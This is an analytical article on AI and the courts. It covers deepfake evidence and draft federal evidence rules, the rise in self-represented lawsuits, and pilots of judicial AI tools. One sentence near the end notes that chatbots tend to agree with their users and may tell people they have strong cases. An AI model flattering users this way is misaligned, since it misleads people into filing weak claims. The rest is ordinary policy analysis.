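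Dismissal stopped the plaintiffs from pursuing the same claims again, even any that had merit. Kolakowski thought this was proportionate and would deter others, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. The plaintiffs contested her tentative ruling but didn't attend the hearing, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

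### Bootstrapping

Yew's third example was a forged property title that becomes an official record before it reaches court. She called this "bootstrapping". It could happen like this:

1. A forger uses AI to produce a deed to an empty lot, with a convincing owner's signature and notary's stamp.
2. The county recorder's office checks that the paperwork is complete and adds the deed to its records.
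3. The forger sells the lot to a buyer who suspects nothing.
4. The buyer sues a neighbour over a fence and proves ownership with certified copies from the recorder.

A party normally has to give the court some reason to think that a document is what it appears to be, but public records are an exception. As Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(1) makes sealed and signed American public records "self-authenticating", so nobody has to testify that they are real. Rule 902 treats certified copies of recorded documents the same way. Section 1600 of California's Evidence Code generally goes further for property records by presuming that the people named in a recorded deed signed it.

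These rules save county officials from testifying in every property dispute. But the recorder's certificate guarantees only that the copy matches the document on file, not that the owner signed the original.

In the fence dispute, neither side has a reason to question the deed, and the true owner isn't in court. She could still challenge the deed if she found out, because a certified copy can be admissible and still be wrong, and a forged deed doesn't transfer ownership. People forged deeds long before AI, which mainly reduces the skill they need. Counties can make this fraud harder by writing to the owner whenever someone records a deed, as some already do. That would probably catch more forgeries than asking judges to inspect certified copies.

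### Will human review become worthless?

People who build the technology agree with much of Yew's prediction. On 15 October 2026, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard from a panel of experts that included Shira Anderson of OpenAI and Devin Norder of Meta. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) reports that Anderson doubted there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Norder said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material.

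Both speakers know the subject well, but they gave opinions, not test results. Both have also worked on watermarks and other labels that record where a file came from, and labels look more valuable if detection is hopeless. But Anderson conceded that each company has its own watermarking system and that none will ever be completely reliable. A forger can also choose a tool that adds no watermark.

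*Mendones* is weak evidence against Yew's view, because judges are most likely to catch the crudest fakes. Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice and badly matched lips in videos made no later than 2025, and a forger with a newer tool might have avoided both. But Maridol Mendones also said that some witnesses were dead, and a better video would not have prevented that.

Questions about a file's history should still help when people can no longer tell whether it is fake by looking at it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has listed eight kinds of fact that could support a claim that a file is fake. They include a missing original file, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts it. A judge can ask for the original file without knowing anything about AI. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight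 concern what someone can see or hear.

This doesn't always work. In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved, and nothing public suggests that a forensic examination detected the fabrication.

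Detection software could help, depending on which videos courts run through it. Suppose a program catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine videos. If 10 videos in 1,000 are fake, it will flag nine fakes and about 50 genuine videos, and dishonest litigants could use those false flags to challenge real evidence. If 500 are fake, it will flag 450 fakes and 25 genuine videos. So even a fairly good detector is a bad way to screen every exhibit, though it could be useful for one that somebody already has reason to doubt.

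Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 (1.6 percent) said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Brinsa reports that most of the 15 had seen this happen once. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, where a Virginia judge has described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images.

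### A bank of university experts

Yew proposed the bank of experts with self-represented litigants in mind. They may not know how to explain their suspicions to a judge and can't afford an expert to do it for them.

Federal judges can already appoint such experts under Rule 706, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discussed in its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2025), and California judges have much the same power under section 730 of the state's Evidence Code. But in civil cases the parties normally split the expert's fee as the judge directs, so a poor litigant would benefit only if a court or university paid.

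A filing in an unrelated lawsuit, *Davis v. Cooprider et al Plaintiffs Motion for Protective Order* (2026), gives a rough idea of the price of a phone examination. An examiner quoted $250 an hour and offered to cap the bill at $1,500 a phone, though some larger iPhones had taken him more than 17 hours. Without the cap, 17 hours would cost $4,250.

If one in a thousand of the roughly 1.2 million new cases in Los Angeles each year needed a $1,500 examination, the court would spend $1.8 million, nearly six times the value of its Learned Hand contract. A court that large may be able to afford this, especially if academics charge less, but it would also need to find enough experts. *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (Axios, July 2025) reported that there weren't enough forensic analysts to check suspected fakes.

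A judge deciding whether to grant an emergency restraining order may also need to rule that day, and an expert who reports in three weeks can only help at a later hearing. If Anderson is right about detection, a professor can't determine whether an image is AI-made by studying it. The experts would be most useful for examining phones, original files and account records.

A bank of experts is still a good idea for disputes where a lot depends on one recording. In other disputes, courts could start with something cheaper, such as a standard list of questions for judges to ask whenever someone calls an exhibit fake. A self-represented mother may not know what metadata is, but she can say that she was at work when the recording was supposedly made.

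### The two draft federal rules

The federal committee has been working on AI evidence for about three years. Its two drafts address different problems:

| | Draft Rule 707 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | AI output that a party openly offers as AI output | Evidence that the other side calls an AI fabrication |
| Example | A face recognition match | A recording of a threat that nobody made |
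| What a party must prove | That the output is reliable | That the item is probably authentic, once the challenger has produced evidence of fabrication |
| Position in late 2026 | Held back for further study | Working draft, not approved |

Rule 702 requires human experts to use reliable methods and apply them properly. Rule 707 would extend those requirements to AI output offered without an expert. It is meant for cases where a witness runs a face recognition program without knowing how it works. It would not have applied to the *Mendones* videos, because the plaintiffs offered them as real testimony.

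The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts need such a rule now, especially in criminal cases. According to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department replied that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The committee's reading is more convincing. As Furman explains, Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI but doesn't clearly apply when there is no expert.

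WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) makes a better objection, that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence because a party could read it as permission to offer AI output without an expert. In May 2026 the committee partly met this concern with a new draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. It also requires advance notice and replaces "machine-generated", which most commenters had found too broad, with "artificial intelligence". The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, a definition that could still include a map app's estimated arrival time.

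The deepfake rule would change who has to prove what. Suppose a father offers a recording in which the mother threatens their child. Under the current Rule 901, he can usually get it admitted by testifying that he recognises her voice. If she says it is fake, the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides whom to believe.

Under draft Rule 901(c), the mother would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had made the recording with generative AI. Her word that it was fake wouldn't be enough, which limits the liar's dividend. If she met that test, the father would have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. His testimony that he recognised her voice ordinarily wouldn't be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. The draft also covers public records, so it could apply to Yew's forged deed, but only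 if someone in court suspected the deed was fake.

Limiting the rule to generative AI seems a mistake. Someone with ordinary editing software could have put the man into the *Mendones* doorbell photograph, and the Texas fabrication may not have involved AI. A victim of either would have to prove which kind of software the forger used before getting the rule's protection. Covering any digital fabrication would be simpler, although it would lead to more challenges.

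The main argument for waiting is that few judges have seen a deepfake dispute. In 2025 the committee decided to keep the draft rule ready in case problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, said getting the rule right justified another year's delay, though officials may still shelve the project.

### State rules

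Neither federal draft would bind California's courts, although states often borrow from the federal rules. Santa Clara County's disclosure rule for urgent filings covers recordings and images, but someone who forges evidence is unlikely to comply with it.

Louisiana went further in 2025 with Act 250, which requires lawyers to verify digital evidence before offering it. In Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*, Judge Schlegel welcomes the law but admits that it might not have stopped the *Mendones* plaintiffs, who had no lawyer. According to DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025), Kolakowski punished them under an older and more general California law, section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Under that section, anyone who files papers, with or without a lawyer, certifies that evidence supports the factual claims in them.

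## Will AI lighten the courts' load or add to it?

So far AI has probably added to the federal courts' load, mainly by helping people sue without a lawyer. There is much less evidence that AI saves judges time, because hardly anyone has measured this properly.

Shlomo Klapper's case for AI in court has four steps. Saxena reports the first three, and the fourth is the premise of Klapper's business:

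1. AI makes legal work cheaper.
2. When legal work is cheaper, people bring more of it to court.
3. The number of judges stays about the same.
4. Courts therefore need AI too.

Klapper profits if courts accept the conclusion, but people with nothing to sell make similar arguments. Karin Schwartz, the California civil judge, expects more disputes and motions as costs fall. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) applies the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

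The first step is hard to dispute. *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), gives the example of a homeowner who pays a contractor $25,000 for a new bathroom, but he never starts work. The sum matters to her but is probably too small to interest a lawyer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was asked for a petition to sue him and wrote a decent one that needed only minor changes.

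### More people suing without a lawyer

The best evidence for the second step comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which analysed about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation.

| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
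| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The 2025 count of self-represented cases was 79 percent above the earlier average. Total filings rose only 14.4 percent, because most cases still involve lawyers on both sides. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 self-represented cases for 2026 as of May. If that figure covers the eight months from October, the full-year total would be about 44,000 at the same rate.

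Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million cases and counted only plaintiffs without lawyers. They filed 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.9 percent afterwards. Their filings rose 55 percent, from 4,152 to 6,423 cases a quarter. Their share of cases had been almost flat for years, then began climbing by about three percentage points a year rather than jumping when ChatGPT came out, as one would expect if people took up the technology gradually. The two studies rely largely on the same federal database, so they don't independently confirm each other.

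A more widely repeated figure is unreliable. *The ChatGPT Plaintiff*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, reports that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose from 4,100 to 6,400 in a year, "a 49% jump", but that increase is actually 56 percent. The firm cites only its own data and doesn't explain how it compiled them. It later repeated the same figures, and *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) repeated the 49 percent. The legal data company Lex Machina has a better figure. It found that people without lawyers filed over 16 percent of federal employment lawsuits in 2025, up from under 10 percent in 2021, according to *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (Olson, 2026).

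Much less is known about state courts, where most of Klapper's customers are. NCSC found that contract cases, which include debt collection, rose 21 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023 in the 28 states with complete data. ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022, so it can't explain that year's larger rise. NCSC also had no data on whether the filers used AI or had lawyers. If AI contributed, it may have helped debt collectors more than ordinary people. In Oregon, ten companies file more than half of the debt cases.

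Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts than in federal ones, because filing there is cheaper and simpler. That is plausible, but the effect could also be smaller, since many people were already suing in state court without a lawyer.

### Is AI the cause?

Neither federal study can prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Jason Tashea of NCSC says nobody has shown that AI is "driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court", according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

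The pattern fits AI well as an explanation. The rise in self-represented cases was concentrated in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. Self-represented patent and product liability cases barely increased. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 10.5 percent of those from 2025 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers and probably has too few from people without lawyers, so it shows that AI writing has reached the courts but not who is using it.

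Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. One is household debt, which had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. But people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, and the growth was in people suing. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

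Another explanation is that federal agencies stopped enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. This may explain some of the 2025 rise, but not the earlier rise to 14.5 percent in the year that ended in September 2024, four months before the administration changed.

The Georgetown response also criticises the AI detector because the benchmark Shah and Levy cite didn't use legal text. This objection is less serious because they also tested the detector on 800 older complaints and got only one false alarm. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has reworded, so the true share may be higher.

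AI is therefore the likeliest main cause, though nobody knows how much of the rise would have happened without it.

### More activity in each case

A court's workload depends on both the number of cases and the amount of activity in each. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (the motions, responses, orders and notices listed in a case's official record) during the first 180 days of each case. In self-represented cases, the average rose 38 percent, from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 in spring 2025. Together with the growth in cases, this raised the total entries per court in self-represented cases by 158 percent. About two-thirds of that increase came from more cases and a third from more activity in each.

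Lawyers are filing more as well. In cases where everyone had a lawyer, the average rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5. This increase is smaller than the one in self-represented cases, but cases with lawyers are about five times as common, so they add more entries in total. If the averages from the 54 courts with full data hold nationwide, cases with lawyers added about 1.1 million entries a year and self-represented cases about 0.6 million. On that estimate, most of the extra paperwork that some judges blame on people without lawyers comes from cases with lawyers.

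An entry can be a one-line notice or a 60-page motion, so these counts can't show whether documents have got longer. The evidence that they have is mostly anecdotal. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) describes longer complaints arriving at a Minneapolis defence firm, many of which look professional but are "legally unsound". A Fisher Phillips lawyer filed an answer to one lawsuit and received a seven-page reply within half an hour. Both accounts come from the defence side, which has to respond to these filings.

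The extra work has not visibly slowed the courts. The share of self-represented cases that finish within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may be working harder or spending less time on each filing, or many of the new entries may need little attention.

### What the Québec pilot found

The Superior Court of Québec ran one of the few structured trials of AI with sitting judges. For 98 days, from December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteers used nine tools built on Microsoft's Copilot. The tools could polish or translate text, find passages in statutes and a family law manual, tidy citations and solve computer problems. The court configured them to refuse requests to draft judgments, interpret the law or summarise long documents.

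The Superior Court of Québec did not measure how much time its AI pilot project saved. Its short summary, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), gives no figure, and the full *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) gives only the judges' impressions. After two months, five of the 17 judges who answered a survey said they had saved significant time, eight said moderate time, and two said little or very little. About 65 percent said their workload had stayed the same.

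Those answers are compatible if the savings were small. The judges held 893 sessions with the tools, or about three per judge per week. If each session saved ten minutes, a judge gained half an hour a week, which is easy to miss in a full workload. The court took the tools away from six judges before the end, and only two of them noticed a gap in their work. Six is a tiny group, but if the tools had been saving them hours, more of them should have noticed.

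The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all the sessions and its own tests. One, in a set of 90 test questions, was an invented first name for a journal article's author. The true number could be higher, since some errors may have gone unnoticed. In the final survey, four of 19 judges agreed that the tools sometimes pointed them in a wrong or misleading direction, and nine said the answers needed significant checking.

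The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the volunteers took too much work. The results are also weak evidence about the more ambitious tools being tested in Los Angeles, which help draft rulings, because Québec's judges mostly used AI to improve text they had already written.

### Controlled trials

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes the most relevant controlled trial, in which people reviewed debt cases with an AI tool called the Default Assistant. The tool made them both faster and more accurate, which may be a first for a study of people doing legal work with AI. Reviewing default judgments would be a good use of AI in courts because debt collectors file in bulk and nobody on the other side is there to point out mistakes.

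The same paper summarises some earlier experiments:

| Study | Participants | Help from AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) | 59 law students | GPT-4 for drafting | Large time savings, little change in quality |
| Nielsen and colleagues (2024) | 206 law students | Highlighted passages in complaints | 30% less time, no measured loss of quality |
| Nielsen and colleagues (2024) | The same group | Summaries of complaints | No gain in speed or quality |
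| Tan and colleagues (2025) | Four software lawyers | Checking data licences | Substantial time savings, accuracy not measured |

The difference between highlights and summaries matters because summarising is one of the tasks judges most often want AI to do. A highlight takes readers to the relevant passage, so they can check it as they read, but readers who don't trust a summary have to read the original as well. Current models write better summaries than 2024 models did, so the result might be different now, but only if readers trusted the summaries enough to skip the original.

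None of the three earlier experiments tested judges. Students may gain more from AI than a judge who has read thousands of complaints and already knows where to look.

### How checking reduces the saving

Suppose a research attorney needs three hours to write a memo on a motion, including reading the 12 cases it cites. With AI, she spends ten minutes giving instructions and waiting, then 30 minutes editing the draft. She appears to have saved two hours and 20 minutes, but she hasn't checked anything yet:

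| Checking | Extra time | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Confirm that each case exists (2 minutes each) | 24 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Also read the relevant passage (6 more minutes each) | 72 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Also read 60 pages of evidence for omissions (1 minute a page) | 60 minutes | 16 minutes lost |

The first check would catch an invented case like *Twigg*, and the second would catch a false quotation like those in *Farris*. After both checks, she still saves 44 minutes, about a quarter of the original time. If she must also read all the evidence to see what the draft left out, she would have been better off writing the memo herself.

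The example is unfavourable to AI in some ways. She might check more quickly if the software linked each claim to its source, and the draft might raise an argument she would have missed. But the example still shows why a court can't learn how much time AI saves by timing the first draft, and the people who check least save the most time.

### Do courts have to use AI?

The third step of Klapper's argument is mostly right about federal judges, because only Congress can create more judgeships and it rarely does. It's less true of others who do a court's work. Schwartz lists hiring more judges, research attorneys and support staff as the first remedy, ahead of AI.

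Courts can also change how they handle cases. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple ones to magistrate judges or special screening procedures. NCSC's *The coming wave*, a training session for courts, covers triage and simpler procedures as well as technology. NCSC also recommends stricter rules for debt collection lawsuits, which might mean fewer weak cases reach a judge.

So the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. AI is one way to cope with more filings, but it would have to save a lot of time to be enough on its own. On the rough national estimate above, docket entries in the first 180 days rose by about 43 percent. To handle that increase in the same number of hours, courts would have to spend about 30 percent less time on each entry. That happens to equal the saving from highlights in the Nielsen experiment, but the students were only reading complaints. Judges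 also have to hold hearings, which highlights don't shorten.

Even so, courts would find it hard to defend refusing all AI if the people filing cases can use it freely. Shah and Levy write that federal policy prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. But the July 2025 guidance is only advisory, so federal judges have more room to experiment than the paper implies.

### Are people with valid claims getting into court?

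Arbel argues that people never pursue most of their legal claims because getting to court is too hard, and that AI could change this even as it strains the courts. The added cases that burden judges may give some people their first chance to be heard.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, believed that four universities had discriminated against Asian American applicants when they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and organisations but couldn't find anyone to take the cases, so he and his son used AI to write the complaints themselves. He told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language. One of the lawsuits has partly survived a motion to dismiss, so at least part of it can proceed, though he could still lose.

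People without lawyers still rarely win. They lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found these changes:

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
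| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The fall in losses is less hopeful than Georgetown Law suggests, because a dismissal is usually a defeat too, and losses and dismissals together fell only from about 79 to 76 percent. The counts are more encouraging than the percentages, with settlements within 180 days rising from about 390 a quarter to more than 900.

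Some of those deals may reflect the cost of fighting the case rather than its merits. Fisher Phillips describes a plaintiff who filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence, then accepted an unusually large settlement that spared the employer the expense of a reply. The plaintiff may also have had a good case.

Cohen-Sasson has more discouraging evidence from a study that scored complaints on signs of AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots favour. Among finished civil rights and other statutory cases, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with high scores and 53.6 percent of the rest. The high-scoring complaints cited more law but were more likely to fail before the defendant had answered.

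This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People who would once have given up may now be filing weaker claims. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so some people may file because a chatbot told them they had a strong case. The finding doesn't contradict Shah and Levy either. High scorers made up about one in six of the finished cases, so their extra dismissals would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one percentage point.

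The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, so the new plaintiffs aren't mainly the poorest. But the number with waivers rose by about 30 percent because there were so many more plaintiffs. AI seems to have helped people at several income levels get into court, although those who could afford the fee gained more.

Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote in dismissing one case that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. Long filings can also hurt the people who submit them. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI's help, until the court threw out her case. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

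### Court chatbots and the practice environment

A chatbot run by a court might avoid some of these problems, because it can stick to procedure. A tenant facing eviction needs to know which form to use, where to send it and when it is due, and can lose a good case by getting any of these wrong. Erica Yew said that other states were developing chatbots like Florida's multilingual one. Some early adopters interviewed by the National Center for State Courts also hoped for such tools, though they worried that AI would bring more and longer filings.

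Neither Yew nor anyone else appears to have published evidence that the Florida chatbot changes what happens to the people who use it. A court could find out by offering a chatbot to a random half of the tenants facing eviction and comparing how many in each group respond on time, keep their homes or reach a settlement. Counting conversations wouldn't be enough, because a tenant can use the chatbot and still miss the deadline.

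In NCSC's practice environment, a judge can discover that a tool invents cases without putting anyone's lawsuit at risk. No published evidence yet shows whether judges who practise there make fewer mistakes or work faster. But the environment would be a good place to run the experiment that Québec dropped, by giving judges the same set of old motions, some with AI and some without, and timing them until they had finished checking.
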